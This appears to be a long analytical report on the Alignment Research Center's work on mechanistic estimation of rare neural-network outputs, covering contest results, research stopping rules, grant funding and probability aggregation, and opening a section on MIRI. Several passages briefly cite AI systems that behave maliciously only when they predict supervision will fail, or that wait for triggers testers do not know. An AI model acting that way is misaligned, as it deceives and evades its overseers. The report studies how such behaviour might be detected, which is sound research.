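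Including higher-order cumulants improves accuracy, but computation grows quickly with the order. Counting duplicates, a layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 second-order cumulants, 17 million third-order ones and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones. Wu and colleagues found a way to store the highest-order cumulants as combinations of smaller arrays, which reduces the computation by a factor of about the network's width.

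The covariance between two different neurons is usually small and shrinks as the network gets wider, so the algorithm can safely cut the series short for them. A neuron's variance does not shrink, so cutting the series short there leaves an error however wide the network gets. The algorithm therefore separately handles terms that involve the same neuron more than once, and sometimes tracks one extra number that summarises the next order up. When the researchers removed these corrections, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

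ARC introduced cumulant propagation in 2022. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the researchers discovered the details that made the method accurate only because they had started trying to beat sampling. This is good evidence that the new target improved the research, whatever it implies about the chance of full success.

### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues published their results in May 2026. They prove that, for random networks of a fixed depth, the basic algorithm matches sampling as the width n grows, with both reaching a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n²/ε². The improved version takes time proportional to n/ε², provided that ε² is no larger than about 1/n². At a width of 1,000 and a tolerance ε of 0.001, this reduces the estimated number of steps from 10^12 to 10^9, ignoring constant factors that could be large.

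The proof covers only polynomial functions, which excludes ReLU, though the researchers believe they could extend it. It also concerns only the average over networks with random weights, so it allows large errors on unusual networks, and a network trained to behave well is very unusual among random ones.

The researchers tested the algorithms on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and depths from 2 to 12, and used about 17 billion samples to find the true averages. At width 256, their best algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers. With four, the factor was mostly between 10 and 100, and sometimes more than 100. With eight, the algorithms started to do worse than sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants.

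These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The new algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware. That matters little for a first demonstration, but a developer would have to pay for the running time.

The rare-event results are more relevant to ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a test that returns 1 if a neuron's value is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Sampling with that much computation is worse than guessing zero for any probability below about 1 in 5,700. The new algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around 1 in 570,000. It beat every method they compared it with down to almost 1 in 57 million.

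This is a much better result for ARC than its language-model experiment, in which methods that searched for rare outputs beat those that extrapolated from the network's activity. The problem is also much easier. The inputs are Gaussian, the weights are random, and the rare event is one number crossing a threshold, whereas a catastrophic action by a trained AI system has no such simple definition.

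The researchers also used their estimates to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, by reducing a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because the algorithm has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student becomes less random as it learns.

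Several of the ideas came from outside ARC. Fischer and colleagues described cumulant propagation for MLPs in 2022 and used second-order cumulants to train small image classifiers. Wright and colleagues published formulas for passing covariances through ReLU networks in 2024. ARC extended the method to any order, worked out how the error shrinks with width, and showed that the extended method beats sampling. Someone else might have done this eventually, which lowers the counterfactual share here, but fewer people are trying to use such estimates to detect deception.

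The May results should raise estimates of full success only slightly. Suppose ARC had a 90% chance of getting results like these if its full plan can work, and a 60% chance if it can't, because random networks are so much easier than trained ones. Someone who started with an estimate of 10% should then raise it to about 14%. Christiano co-wrote the paper and gave his 10% estimate after it came out, so raising his estimate because of the paper would count the same evidence twice.

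### The gap to trained networks

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, which establishes a claim for a first case and then shows that if it holds for one case, it holds for the next. Every network starts training with random weights, so the results on random networks are part of the first case. To explain a fully trained network, ARC would also need a method of updating its explanation after each small change that training makes to the weights, keeping it accurate each time.

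Cumulant propagation fails on trained networks because it assumes that the low-order cumulants matter most. Training can make one relationship among many neurons very important. An algorithm that stops at the third or fourth order would miss it, and one that tracked every relationship would take too long to run. ARC hopes to use an explanation of the network to identify which relationships to track.

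One idea is for the explanation to describe a different random process, for which the trained weights would be a typical draw. The estimator could then treat the trained network as random, but with a more complicated kind of randomness. ARC does not think this works as it stands. For example, a network might first scramble its own weights irreversibly and then compute with the result, so a description of the original weights could be of little help.

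ARC has tried a simpler case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which training adjusts only the outgoing weights and the incoming weights stay random. Neyman divided this into two problems. The first is to find an estimator that works for any outgoing weights, given a suitable explanation. The second is to find a fast algorithm that produces the explanation from a record of the training. In November 2025, ARC knew what information the explanation should contain and believed it could collect that information during training. But it did not yet have an efficient way to turn the information into an estimate unless the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

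Winer acknowledged in his 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that ARC still does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. He writes that good examples in simple settings would be a big advance "and continued failure will be a huge red flag," but he does not say how long the failure would have to continue.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC also opened part of the problem to outsiders by launching the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions. Contestants write a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates each neuron's average output on Gaussian inputs. The score depends on the error in the last layer and the amount of computation used. According to AIcrowd, the final ranking comes from running each team's program on unseen networks, so contestants gain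 nothing by fitting their programs to the public examples.

The contest allows any method, including sampling. When it announced the contest, ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. It acknowledged that its own methods broke down as networks got deeper, and hoped that contestants would find improvements.

The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers. Phase 1 opened on 18 June with $50,000 in prizes and networks four times as deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). ARC's approach did badly on these deeper networks. The organisers acknowledged in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling.

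*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports one team's finding that the gain from ARC's third-order version of cumulant propagation fell from a factor of 46 with four layers to 1.3 with 32, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory even on a machine with 122 gigabytes. The published entry with the lowest error used a rough analytic calculation to identify neurons that would almost always be on or off, then sampled only the uncertain ones. Looking at the weights therefore helped, but mainly by making sampling more efficient. The survey doesn't cover the leading teams' methods, because those teams had published nothing.

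For Phase 2, which offered another $100,000, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep. They said they wanted to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, raised to the power of the highest order the algorithm tracks. That ratio fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2, which should reduce the error at third order by a factor of about 500.

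Cumulant propagation did much better on the new networks. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a third-order version that ranked tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard on 10 September, with a score about 200 times better than sampling's. ARC's own third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the permitted computation. 504aldo, working alone and with the AI model Claude writing all the code, reduced the computation to about a quarter of the limit. The leading entries were more accurate and used even less computation, but 504aldo could not identify their methods.

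Submissions closed on 17 October, and one contestant gave 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. The interim scores show that outsiders could improve on ARC's algorithm within a few months, at least for wide networks, but they don't show whether the best entries avoided sampling. For deep, narrow networks, the evidence from Phase 1 favours sampling. All of this concerns random networks, so even a clear win for cumulant propagation would leave the harder part of ARC's plan untested.

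### Continuing in stages

A team with a 10% chance of success can work for a year and then decide whether to continue, instead of committing to five years now. Christiano encourages this approach in *Returning to ARC*, where he says that if ARC fails, there is "a significant probability" that it will find out within 6 to 12 months. Counting from the summer of 2026, that would be between early and mid-2027.

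Suppose the full programme takes five years and has a 10% chance of being workable, meaning that it would fully succeed if allowed to finish. It is then workable in 100 of 1,000 possible futures. After one year the team takes a test, which it has an 80% chance of passing if the programme is workable and a 20% chance if it isn't. The team passes in 80 of the 100 workable futures and in 180 of the other 900. A pass therefore raises the chance that the programme is workable from 10% to 31% (80 in 260), and a failure lowers it to 2.7% (20 in 740).

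If the team stops whenever it fails the test, it always spends the first year but spends the other four only 26% of the time. The expected cost is

1 + 0.26 × 4 = 2.04 years,

compared with five years for a team that never stops. The team that stops still succeeds in 80 of the 1,000 futures, so it keeps 8 of the original 10 percentage points while doing about two-fifths of the work.

This can change whether the team should start. In the illustrative case used for Christiano's estimate, a 10% chance of success reduces the risk of an AI takeover by 0.4 percentage points in expectation. If the team's other work would reduce the risk by 0.1 points a year, it would achieve 0.5 points over five years, so the team should turn down a five-year commitment. But the staged plan achieves 0.32 points in expectation and takes 2.04 years on average, in which the other work would achieve only 0.20 points,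 so the team should start without committing to all five years.

Whether a team should stop after a failed test also depends on what else it could work on. At a 2.7% chance of success, four more years would be worth about 0.11 points, or 0.027 a year. That justifies continuing if the team has no better option, but most experienced AI safety researchers can probably find one, so they should usually stop.

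All of this depends on how well the test distinguishes a workable programme from an unworkable one. The table compares the example's test with one that is too easy and one that is very hard, again assuming that the team stops if the programme fails the test.

| Test | Chance of passing if workable / if not | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure | Expected years | Success kept, in points |
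|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 80% / 20% | 31% | 2.7% | 2.0 | 8 of 10 |
| Too easy | 80% / 60% | 13% | 5.3% | 3.5 | 8 of 10 |
| Very hard | 30% / 2% | 63% | 7.4% | 1.2 | 3 of 10 |

An easy test saves less time because an unworkable programme will often pass it. Passing a very hard test would be excellent news, but failing one is only weak evidence that a programme is unworkable, and a team that stopped after failing would give up most of its chance of success.

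In the first row, the team recognises 80% of unworkable programmes within a year, but Christiano's "significant probability" may mean something lower. If it means 40%, ARC's situation is closer to the second row, and waiting a year will save less than the example suggests.

### Which results would count as a pass

More success with random networks would be only weak evidence that ARC's approach can work on trained ones. ARC has already beaten sampling on wide random networks, and most of Matolcsi's objections concern trained models. Finding an efficient method for deep random networks would be quite likely even if nobody could ever explain a trained network. The method would still be worth having, since ARC's first case is incomplete without it.

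The 432-parameter network in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny trained models, is at the other extreme. ARC says that a mechanistic estimate matching sampling on most of the collection's larger models, including this one, would be "a major research breakthrough". Requiring that within a year would be a poor test, because ARC could easily fail it even if the plan would have worked by the third year.

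The network with one trained layer seems closer to the test in the example. ARC defined the problem precisely in 2025 and has solved part of it. A full solution would include finding the explanation automatically, the step Christiano considers riskiest. Neyman admits that the setting is narrow, so passing might justify a smaller increase than the one to 31%. But if ARC still hasn't solved the problem by the summer of 2027, after about two years of work, it would be hard to believe that the same approach will soon work on language models. Matolcsi's condition, a single method that explains several small networks trained on different tasks, would be a stronger test but would probably take longer.

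The details of the test matter as much as the choice of problem. ARC should have to run its method on newly trained networks, because a researcher can spend months finding a trick that works on one familiar example. The computation counted should include what the method uses to find the explanation. The method should also be compared with the best available form of sampling, since Wu and colleagues found that a simple improvement called quasi-Monte Carlo can make sampling up to ten times as efficient. AIcrowd has already built much of what such a test would need, including a program that counts operations and a final run on unseen networks.

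Part of the judgement will be harder to automate, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". For example, 504aldo's entry replaces a compute-intensive part of the fourth-order calculation with a formula whose constants come from measurements on eight sample networks. The formula nearly halves the error, but 504aldo cannot explain why it works. A strict judge might object that it assumes unseen networks resemble the ones measured, while a lenient judge might accept it as a reasonable approximation. Judges could disagree in the same way about a result that ARC presented as a pass.

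### Who would decide

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano does not name a result that would make the organisation stop. He is ready to give up on methods that scale worse than training, but ARC could then try another method. Without a rule for the whole programme, the decision to stop falls to the people who run it. They understand the research best and will often recognise failure before anyone else. They also have the most to lose by admitting it, and those who become pessimistic tend to leave.

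The contest shows how much a result can depend on details the organisers control. If a funder had made further support conditional on cumulant propagation beating sampling on the contest's networks, ARC would probably have failed in July and passed in September, mainly because the networks had changed shape. The change was reasonable for a contest meant to produce new ideas, but it would have made the funder's test worthless.

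The contest's prizes show two ways to settle such questions. Three of the Phase 2 prizes, worth $80,000 in total, depend only on the score. The fourth, worth $20,000, goes to the entry that most advances ARC's agenda, and under AIcrowd's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* ARC chooses the winner at its discretion. A test of the whole programme would need both a score and human judgment. A computer could compare the errors and the compute used, but people would have to decide whether the method is mechanistic and whether it has a chance of working on larger networks. At least one of them should be someone like Matolcsi, who has no job at stake and has said in advance what would impress him. ARC could publish the problem, the date and the judges' names before it knows the result.

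Stopping rules also have drawbacks. Researchers who expect a test in a year may choose problems they can finish by then, even if harder ones matter more. They may also refuse a job that could end after twelve months, and a team of about ten people would suffer if two of them left. A funder could reduce this problem by promising six months' pay after a failed test, so that people have time to write up what they learned and find other work. In the example, this adds 0.74 × 0.5, or 0.37 years, to the expected cost, bringing it to about 2.4 years. That is still less than half the cost of promising all five years at the start.

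## Grants to ARC and public funding for estimation theory

Donors have mostly given ARC general support, which it can spend as it likes. None of the published grant descriptions mentions a test that ARC must pass or an estimated chance of success.

### Who has paid for the work

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave ARC $265,000 in March 2022. In November it recommended another $1.25 million over two years. It explained the second grant in two sentences, saying that ARC focused on alignment techniques that developers could adopt in existing systems and that would scale to future ones. As of November 2025, its list of grants to ARC contained only these two.

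Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, gave more than both grants combined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $2,179,000 from him for ARC, the largest award in that round and more than a fifth of the roughly $9.5 million listed.

ARC returned a fourth grant, $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC explained that it had decided the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC called the decision straightforward because it had spent little of the money and had "other supporters happy to fill our funding gap".

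All of these grants went to ARC as a whole, while it was also building its evaluations team. In 2023, donors began to earmark grants for the evaluations team. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $3,247,000 for that team. The Future of Life Institute's *Alignment Research Center* (2023) lists another $1,401,000, partly to create measurements on which AI companies could base commitments. The Longtermism Fund (2023) added $220,000.

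| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $265,000 | General support |
| 2022 | FTX Foundation | $1,250,000 | Returned |
| Late 2022 | Jaan Tallinn | $2,179,000 | General support |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,250,000 | General support for two years |
| Early 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3,247,000 | Evaluations |
| July 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $1,401,000 | Evaluations |
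| August 2023 | Longtermism Fund | $220,000 | Evaluations |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | $197,000 | General support |

Only the last grant came after the evaluations team had left to become METR, so it is the only one that clearly paid for theory. The evaluations team received about $4.9 million in earmarked funds in 2023. The grant descriptions don't show how ARC divided the $3.7 million of general support that it kept from 2022. Even ARC's online fundraiser for theory, *Donate to the ARC Theory project*, collected unrestricted gifts, though anyone giving more than $10,000 could ask for a restriction.

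ARC's accounts have the same problem. It spent about $150,000 in 2021, according to tax data compiled by Grantable, and $1.4 million in 2022, when it had eight employees, according to Intellispect. Spending reached $6.3 million in 2023 and $9.1 million in 2024. But the 2023 figure includes the evaluations team for most of the year, and half of the 2024 figure is a $4.5 million grant from ARC to another organisation, probably METR. That leaves at most about $4.6 million for the rest of ARC's work that year. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024 and took in $13.6 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*.

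ARC had $3.7 million in assets at the end of 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund Recommendations*, a copy of the fund's own list, lists no 2025 award to ARC. Open Philanthropy had also made no new grant to ARC by November 2025, so ARC must have relied that year on its reserves or on donors who don't publish their gifts.

### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, explained its general approach to long shots in a 2016 post, *Hits-based Giving*. He compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few very successful investments pay for many failures. Under this approach, a funder should accept a project that is more than 90% likely to fail if success would be valuable enough. His examples of past hits included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research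 that led to the contraceptive pill.

Karnofsky concluded from this that a funder looking for hits should not insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, because projects that have those usually have other funders. It should not expect to justify every decision fully in writing. He preferred to rely on a few people who had studied a project closely, and to limit how many others had to approve it.

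ARC fits this description well. Achieving its goal would be very valuable, few others are pursuing it, and Christiano's 10% matches the level of risk that Karnofsky was prepared to accept. The approach also explains why a $1.25 million grant can come with a two-sentence explanation. But a funder that doesn't require evidence, agreement or a written argument gives up the usual ways of telling whether a project's chance of success is 10% or 0.1%.

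After ten years, venture capitalists know which companies succeeded and can judge whether they chose well. A donor to ARC will learn whether the research worked, because ARC will either be able to explain trained networks or not. It will be much harder to learn whether the research prevented a disaster, since the disaster might not have happened even without it. Past long shots that succeeded don't help to set the odds, because nobody has a matching list of those that failed.

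The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Tallinn and other donors, built a similar preference into its procedure. In the 2022 round that supported ARC, six advisers each drew a curve for every applicant, showing how much the next dollar would be worth as the grant grew. Tallinn drew similar curves to show how much he valued deferring to each adviser, and software used all the curves to propose grants. The fund says the system generally favours applicants that at least one adviser is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable. A single enthusiastic adviser can therefore get a long shot funded, even if that adviser is mistaken.

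### What money can buy for a small team

In September 2026, the Alignment Research Center listed five full-time researchers, including Christiano and Hilton, and one person in operations. Its recruitment page, *Researcher*, gives salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 for most people. Six salaries at the midpoint of that range would total $1.65 million a year. With taxes, office space and computing, the total might be $2.5 million a year, or $10 million over four years.

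This is little money for the benefit Christiano expects. If $10 million reduces the risk of an AI takeover by 0.4 percentage points, that is 0.04 points per million dollars. In 2025, Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months on a single call for technical AI safety research. To do as well per dollar, those grants would have to lower the risk by 1.6 points. If ARC's chance of full success is 1%, the grants would have to lower the risk by only 0.16 points, which is still far from trivial.

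The calculation counts only what the donor pays, and by that measure almost any small team of talented people looks cheap. It leaves out the value of the other work ARC's researchers could do, which their salaries don't measure. Christiano, for example, took no pay in 2023, according to Lucidodata's *Alignment Research Center*. Suppose each of the five could reduce takeover risk by 0.01 points a year in another job. Over four years, they would together give up 0.2 points, which is half the benefit of ARC's work at a 10% chance of success and five times the benefit at 1%.

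A donor should count the loss of the researchers' other work if they would take other jobs without the grant. If they would stay at ARC on someone else's money, the grant doesn't cause that loss, but it doesn't add their work at ARC either.

In 2022, ARC could give up $1.25 million because others would replace it. A new donation to ARC at that time would probably have mainly freed its other supporters to give elsewhere, so its value would have depended on what they funded instead. Funding was tighter for other researchers. The post *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reported that the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers, did not have enough money for all the grants it wanted to make.

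Extra money also may not raise the chance of success much. If the first $10 million pays for the present team and gives it a 10% chance, a second $10 million might raise the chance only to 11%. The full $20 million would then reduce risk by an average of 0.022 points per million dollars, but the second $10 million would reduce it by only 0.004 points per million. Someone considering a new grant needs the second figure, which can't be calculated from Christiano's 10% alone.

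The obstacle to ARC's growth is finding people who can do the work. Candidates take a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, then have a day of on-site interviews. Many start as visiting researchers for one to three months, and ARC expects to offer about half of them permanent jobs. In October 2025, after four years of hiring, it had five permanent staff and up to four temporary ones. Christiano still expects ARC to grow quickly, and some of the new money would go to engineering and AI tools that could let the same researchers do more.

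A small team is also vulnerable to departures. If each of five researchers has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all five will still be there after three years is about 21%. Mark Xu and Eric Neyman, who wrote two of the most useful accounts of ARC's plan, are not among the five. A replacement may be just as good, but would have to learn an agenda that Matolcsi found hard to understand after more than a year at ARC. Donors can reduce this risk by paying for clear written explanations of the research, which would also let outsiders continue it if ARC closed.

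By 2024, Tallinn's advisers were recommending much less for ARC. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), ARC received $197,000 out of $19 million. Timaeus, which also does theoretical research on how neural networks learn, got $343,000, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, got more than $1 million. The advisers may have lost confidence in ARC, but even those who believed in its plan could have judged that more money would do more good elsewhere, because ARC had entered the year with $7.4 million in assets and had a much smaller team after the split.

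### Ten long shots at once

A funder doesn't have to care much about the fate of one project. If it supports ten independent projects with a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65.

Christiano makes a version of this argument in *Returning to ARC*. He writes that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising as ARC, some of the gambles would succeed and the risk would fall greatly. Open Philanthropy's $40 million would pay for four such projects at $10 million each, and there would be a 34% chance that at least one worked.

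Both figures depend on the projects failing for different reasons. They would not hold if all ten projects needed the same assumption to be true in order to succeed, for example that people can extract reliable information from a network's internals.

| Ten projects | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent, 10% each | 65% |
| Shared assumption has a 50% chance; 20% each if it is true | 45% |
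| Shared assumption has a 20% chance; 50% each if it is true | 20% |
| All succeed or fail together, 10% chance | 10% |
| Independent, 1% each | 10% |

In the first four rows, each project has a 10% chance of success, and the funder gets one success on average. When the projects share an assumption, their successes coincide. This matters in AI safety because a second complete solution adds much less than the first. It wouldn't matter to a venture capitalist who earned the same profit from each success.

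The last row shows the more serious problem for a funder that relies on stated probabilities. If every team overestimates its chances tenfold, ten projects together have about the same chance of producing a success as the funder expected from one. Getting back to 65% would take about 105 independent projects, and the field probably doesn't have enough researchers for that many.

Correlation between projects can also be an argument for funding ARC. A funder that already supports nine projects of the kind in the table's second row has a 43% chance of at least one success. A tenth project of the same kind would add 1.3 percentage points, whereas an independent project with the same 10% chance of success would add 5.7. If Christiano is right that existing alignment methods tend to fail together, ARC should look better as part of a portfolio than alone. The advantage is smaller for a funder that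 already supports ambitious interpretability research, which could fail for the same reasons as ARC's work.

### Paying for the problem

A funder can also support research on rare failures without funding ARC. Open Philanthropy (2025) included "White-box estimation of rare misbehavior", which uses a model's internals, among the 21 research areas in its call for proposals. The guide to the call, *TAIS RFP* (2025), marks the funder's favourite areas with a star and those with a high bar for support with a dagger. Estimation of rare misbehaviour has neither mark, but "New moonshots for aligning superintelligence" has a dagger, so even a funder known for backing long shots was wary of new ones in this field.

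Public money is also available through the Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The government launched it in July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The largest possible grant is similar in size to the one Open Philanthropy gave ARC in November 2022. In February 2026 the government announced that the fund had grown to £27 million and that the first round had supported 60 projects.

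The programme publishes a list of problems it wants people to work on. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* covers three approaches: low probability estimation, AI systems that keep explicit track of their own uncertainty, and logical languages for checking informal reasoning. AISI takes its definition of low probability estimation from Wu and Hilton. Like ARC, it wants to catch AI systems that misbehave only when they can predict that supervision will fail.

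AISI suggests starting by either finding new methods for Wu and Hilton's benchmark or extending their work to "eliciting bad contexts". This means determining whether a model contains enough information for someone to construct the situations in which it would behave maliciously. The problem is close to the weakness Xu conceded in ARC's plan, where a model waits for a trigger that its testers don't know about. If the model's weights contain enough information about the trigger, testers might be able to find it.

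Neither problem requires a mechanistic estimate. An applicant could propose a better form of importance sampling, which ARC would regard as missing the point. This freedom is an advantage for a funder, because a group that improves sampling and a group that tries to replace it will probably fail for different reasons. It also makes the work less dependent on five people in Berkeley. But a university group with a short grant will naturally choose a problem it can finish, and the hardest parts of ARC's plan may need several years of work by people who agree on an approach.

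Success by these groups would make ARC less necessary. In the illustrative case used for Christiano's estimate, the chance of full success is 6% without ARC's work and 10% with it. Suppose outside grants raise these figures to 8% and 11%. The world is better off, but ARC now adds three percentage points instead of four, and its counterfactual share falls from 0.4 to 0.27. A funder that supports both should not count the same success twice.

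### What to make of a stated 10%

Funders usually hear about a project's chances from the people who want to do it. The selection Matolcsi described among ARC's staff also happens before anyone joins, because people who think a plan is hopeless don't apply for money to pursue it.

A funder can overestimate applicants' chances of success even if nobody exaggerates and the errors cancel out. For example, suppose 100 research plans each have a 2% chance of success, but 20 teams estimate theirs at 10% and the other 80 at zero. The average estimate is right, but the 80 teams give up, so the funder meets only the other 20. It expects two successes from them when it should expect 0.4.

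James Smith and Robert Winkler described the general problem in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, because that option's value is likely to have been overestimated. In one of their examples, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The disappointment grows with more options or noisier estimates. Christiano chose the job that looked best to him from many possible ones in 2026, so the curse applies to his decision as well as to a funder's.

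Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what is typical for projects of its kind, and to move it further if the estimate is less reliable. Suppose that 10 of 100 plans have a 10% chance of success and the other 90 have a 1% chance. Each team has an 80% chance of correctly recognising which kind of plan it has. Eight of the good plans and 18 of the poor ones will then come with a stated probability of 10%. The average chance among those 26 is

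(8 × 10% + 18 × 1%) / 26 = 3.8%.

If the teams were right 95% of the time, the answer would be 7.1%. A funder therefore needs to know how well researchers judge their own plans and how often such plans succeed, but it has little evidence about either. ARC's 2022 forecast of its own progress was too optimistic, which favours a larger discount, but a single forecast is weak evidence.

### An outside estimate

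Prediction markets are one source of estimates from people outside a project. The play-money market Manifold's *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* stood at 26% in September 2025. That is much higher than Christiano's estimate for full success, but the market's criteria are far easier to meet. It resolves to yes if ARC's approach leads to a verification technique that is the best available in some important respect, or if a large AI company says publicly that ARC's theory is central to part of its research. It can also resolve to yes if the agenda fails but inspires work that leads to an advance. A public statement by Christiano that the research had substantially advanced alignment would also be enough, so the market is not fully independent of ARC's opinion.

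The question is stricter than full success in one way, because the advance has to be clear by 1 January 2027. It would resolve to no if the mathematics succeeded but wasn't directly useful for alignment, or if ARC could detect anomalies only in toy settings. ARC's results on wide random networks, published after the date of that price, seem closer to these cases than to a yes. The market's creator promised not to bet because resolving the question will require a subjective judgement.

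There was also very little trading, so the price may reflect the views of two or three people, with few others trading to correct it if it was wrong. At most, the 26% is weak evidence that a few outsiders in 2025 thought ARC had a reasonable chance of producing something useful. It is almost no help in judging whether the chance of full success is closer to 10% or 0.1%.

### Averaging 10% with nearly zero

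A funder that trusts Christiano and Matolcsi equally might average their estimates. The average is about 5% whether Matolcsi's "~0%" means 0.01% or one in a billion, so this scepticism, however strong, can at most halve the value of the project.

Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two probabilities. Under this mean, a disagreement between 10% and 1% counts as the same size as one between 1% and 0.1%. The table shows the result for several interpretations of Matolcsi's number, and the reduction in takeover risk in the illustrative case.

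| Meaning of "~0%" | Ordinary average | Reduction, in points | Geometric mean | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.2 | 1% | 0.04 |
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.2 | 0.3% | 0.013 |
| 0.0001% | 5% | 0.2 | 0.03% | 0.001 |

The ordinary average makes sense if the funder thinks that one of the two men understands the plan correctly but doesn't know which one. There is then a 50% chance that the project has a 10% chance of success and a 50% chance that the money is wasted, so the overall chance of success is 5%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both estimates are rough measurements of the same thing and either could be wrong by a large factor. But it also gives a confident pessimist enormous influence. Anyone who estimates zero can veto a project, so a funder looking for hits would reject most of them.

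The disagreement about ARC looks more like the first case. Christiano and Matolcsi disagree about what the plan requires, and learning who was right would move a funder most of the way to one of their numbers. The ordinary average is therefore the better starting point, but the weights need not be equal. Christiano knows the 2026 plan, while Matolcsi knew an earlier one, which is a reason to give Christiano's estimate more weight. But Matolcsi has no job or reputation at stake in ARC's success, which counts in favour of his estimate. The average would fall below 1% only if a funder gave Christiano's estimate less than a tenth of the weight.

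That may be less extreme than it sounds, because there are more than two opinions to count. Most researchers who have looked at ARC's plan and decided to work on something else have never published an estimate. If nine of them would say zero for every one who says 10%, the average is 1%. But many decline to join for reasons unrelated to the odds, such as a better offer or not knowing the right mathematics, and few have studied the plan as closely as Matolcsi. A funder could ask some of them for their estimates and reasons, which would cost very little compared with a million-dollar grant.

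A funder should also avoid correcting for selection twice. It discounts the estimates it hears because pessimists are missing from the group that gives them. If it then finds the missing pessimists and averages in their estimates, it repeats much of that correction. Cutting Christiano's 10% to 3.8% and then halving it for Matolcsi would give 1.9%, which is probably too low if Matolcsi is one of the missing pessimists the first cut allowed for.

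In its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund supplemented the recommendations of three groups of advisers with those of a simulated adviser, which valued each applicant at the equally weighted average of all twelve advisers' valuations. The simulated adviser gave ARC, a speculative project, $38,000, or 2.2% of the money it allocated. The main group of six gave ARC 1.2% of its money, and the other two groups gave 0.5% and nothing. The sums are small and the advisers also had ARC's reserves to consider, but the result is consistent with averaging, which preserves much of one adviser's high valuation even when others see no value in a project. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the same kind of averaging for the following year.

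How much this matters depends on what else the money could do. If the best alternative use of $10 million would reduce takeover risk by 0.1 percentage points, ARC matches it at a 2.5% chance of full success, ignoring by-products. A funder that averages Christiano with Matolcsi gets 5% and should support ARC, and so should one that discounts Christiano's number to 3.8%. A funder that uses the geometric mean gets 1% or less, as does one that counts nine silent sceptics, and both should choose the alternative. If the by-products are worth the 0.04 points assumed earlier, the break-even chance falls to 1.5%, but those last two funders should still choose the alternative.

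## MIRI's theory programme, funded as a long shot and later ended

In 2016, more than five years before its first grant to ARC, Open Philanthropy faced a similar choice over whether to fund the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another small Berkeley nonprofit whose mathematics most AI researchers thought had no practical use. MIRI has since ended most of the research that Open Philanthropy supported, so we can compare the reasoning behind the grants with the outcome, which nobody can yet do for ARC.

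### A theory of ideal agents

MIRI set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024). Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral, but he soon decided that this was wrong. Around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem, and in 2013 it made a mathematical programme called Agent Foundations its main work.

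*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains MIRI's aim using the history of chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches a tree of every possible continuation. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers could now see what a practical program should approximate. MIRI wanted similar foundations for general intelligence, so that developers could understand why an AI system should behave well in situations they had never tested.

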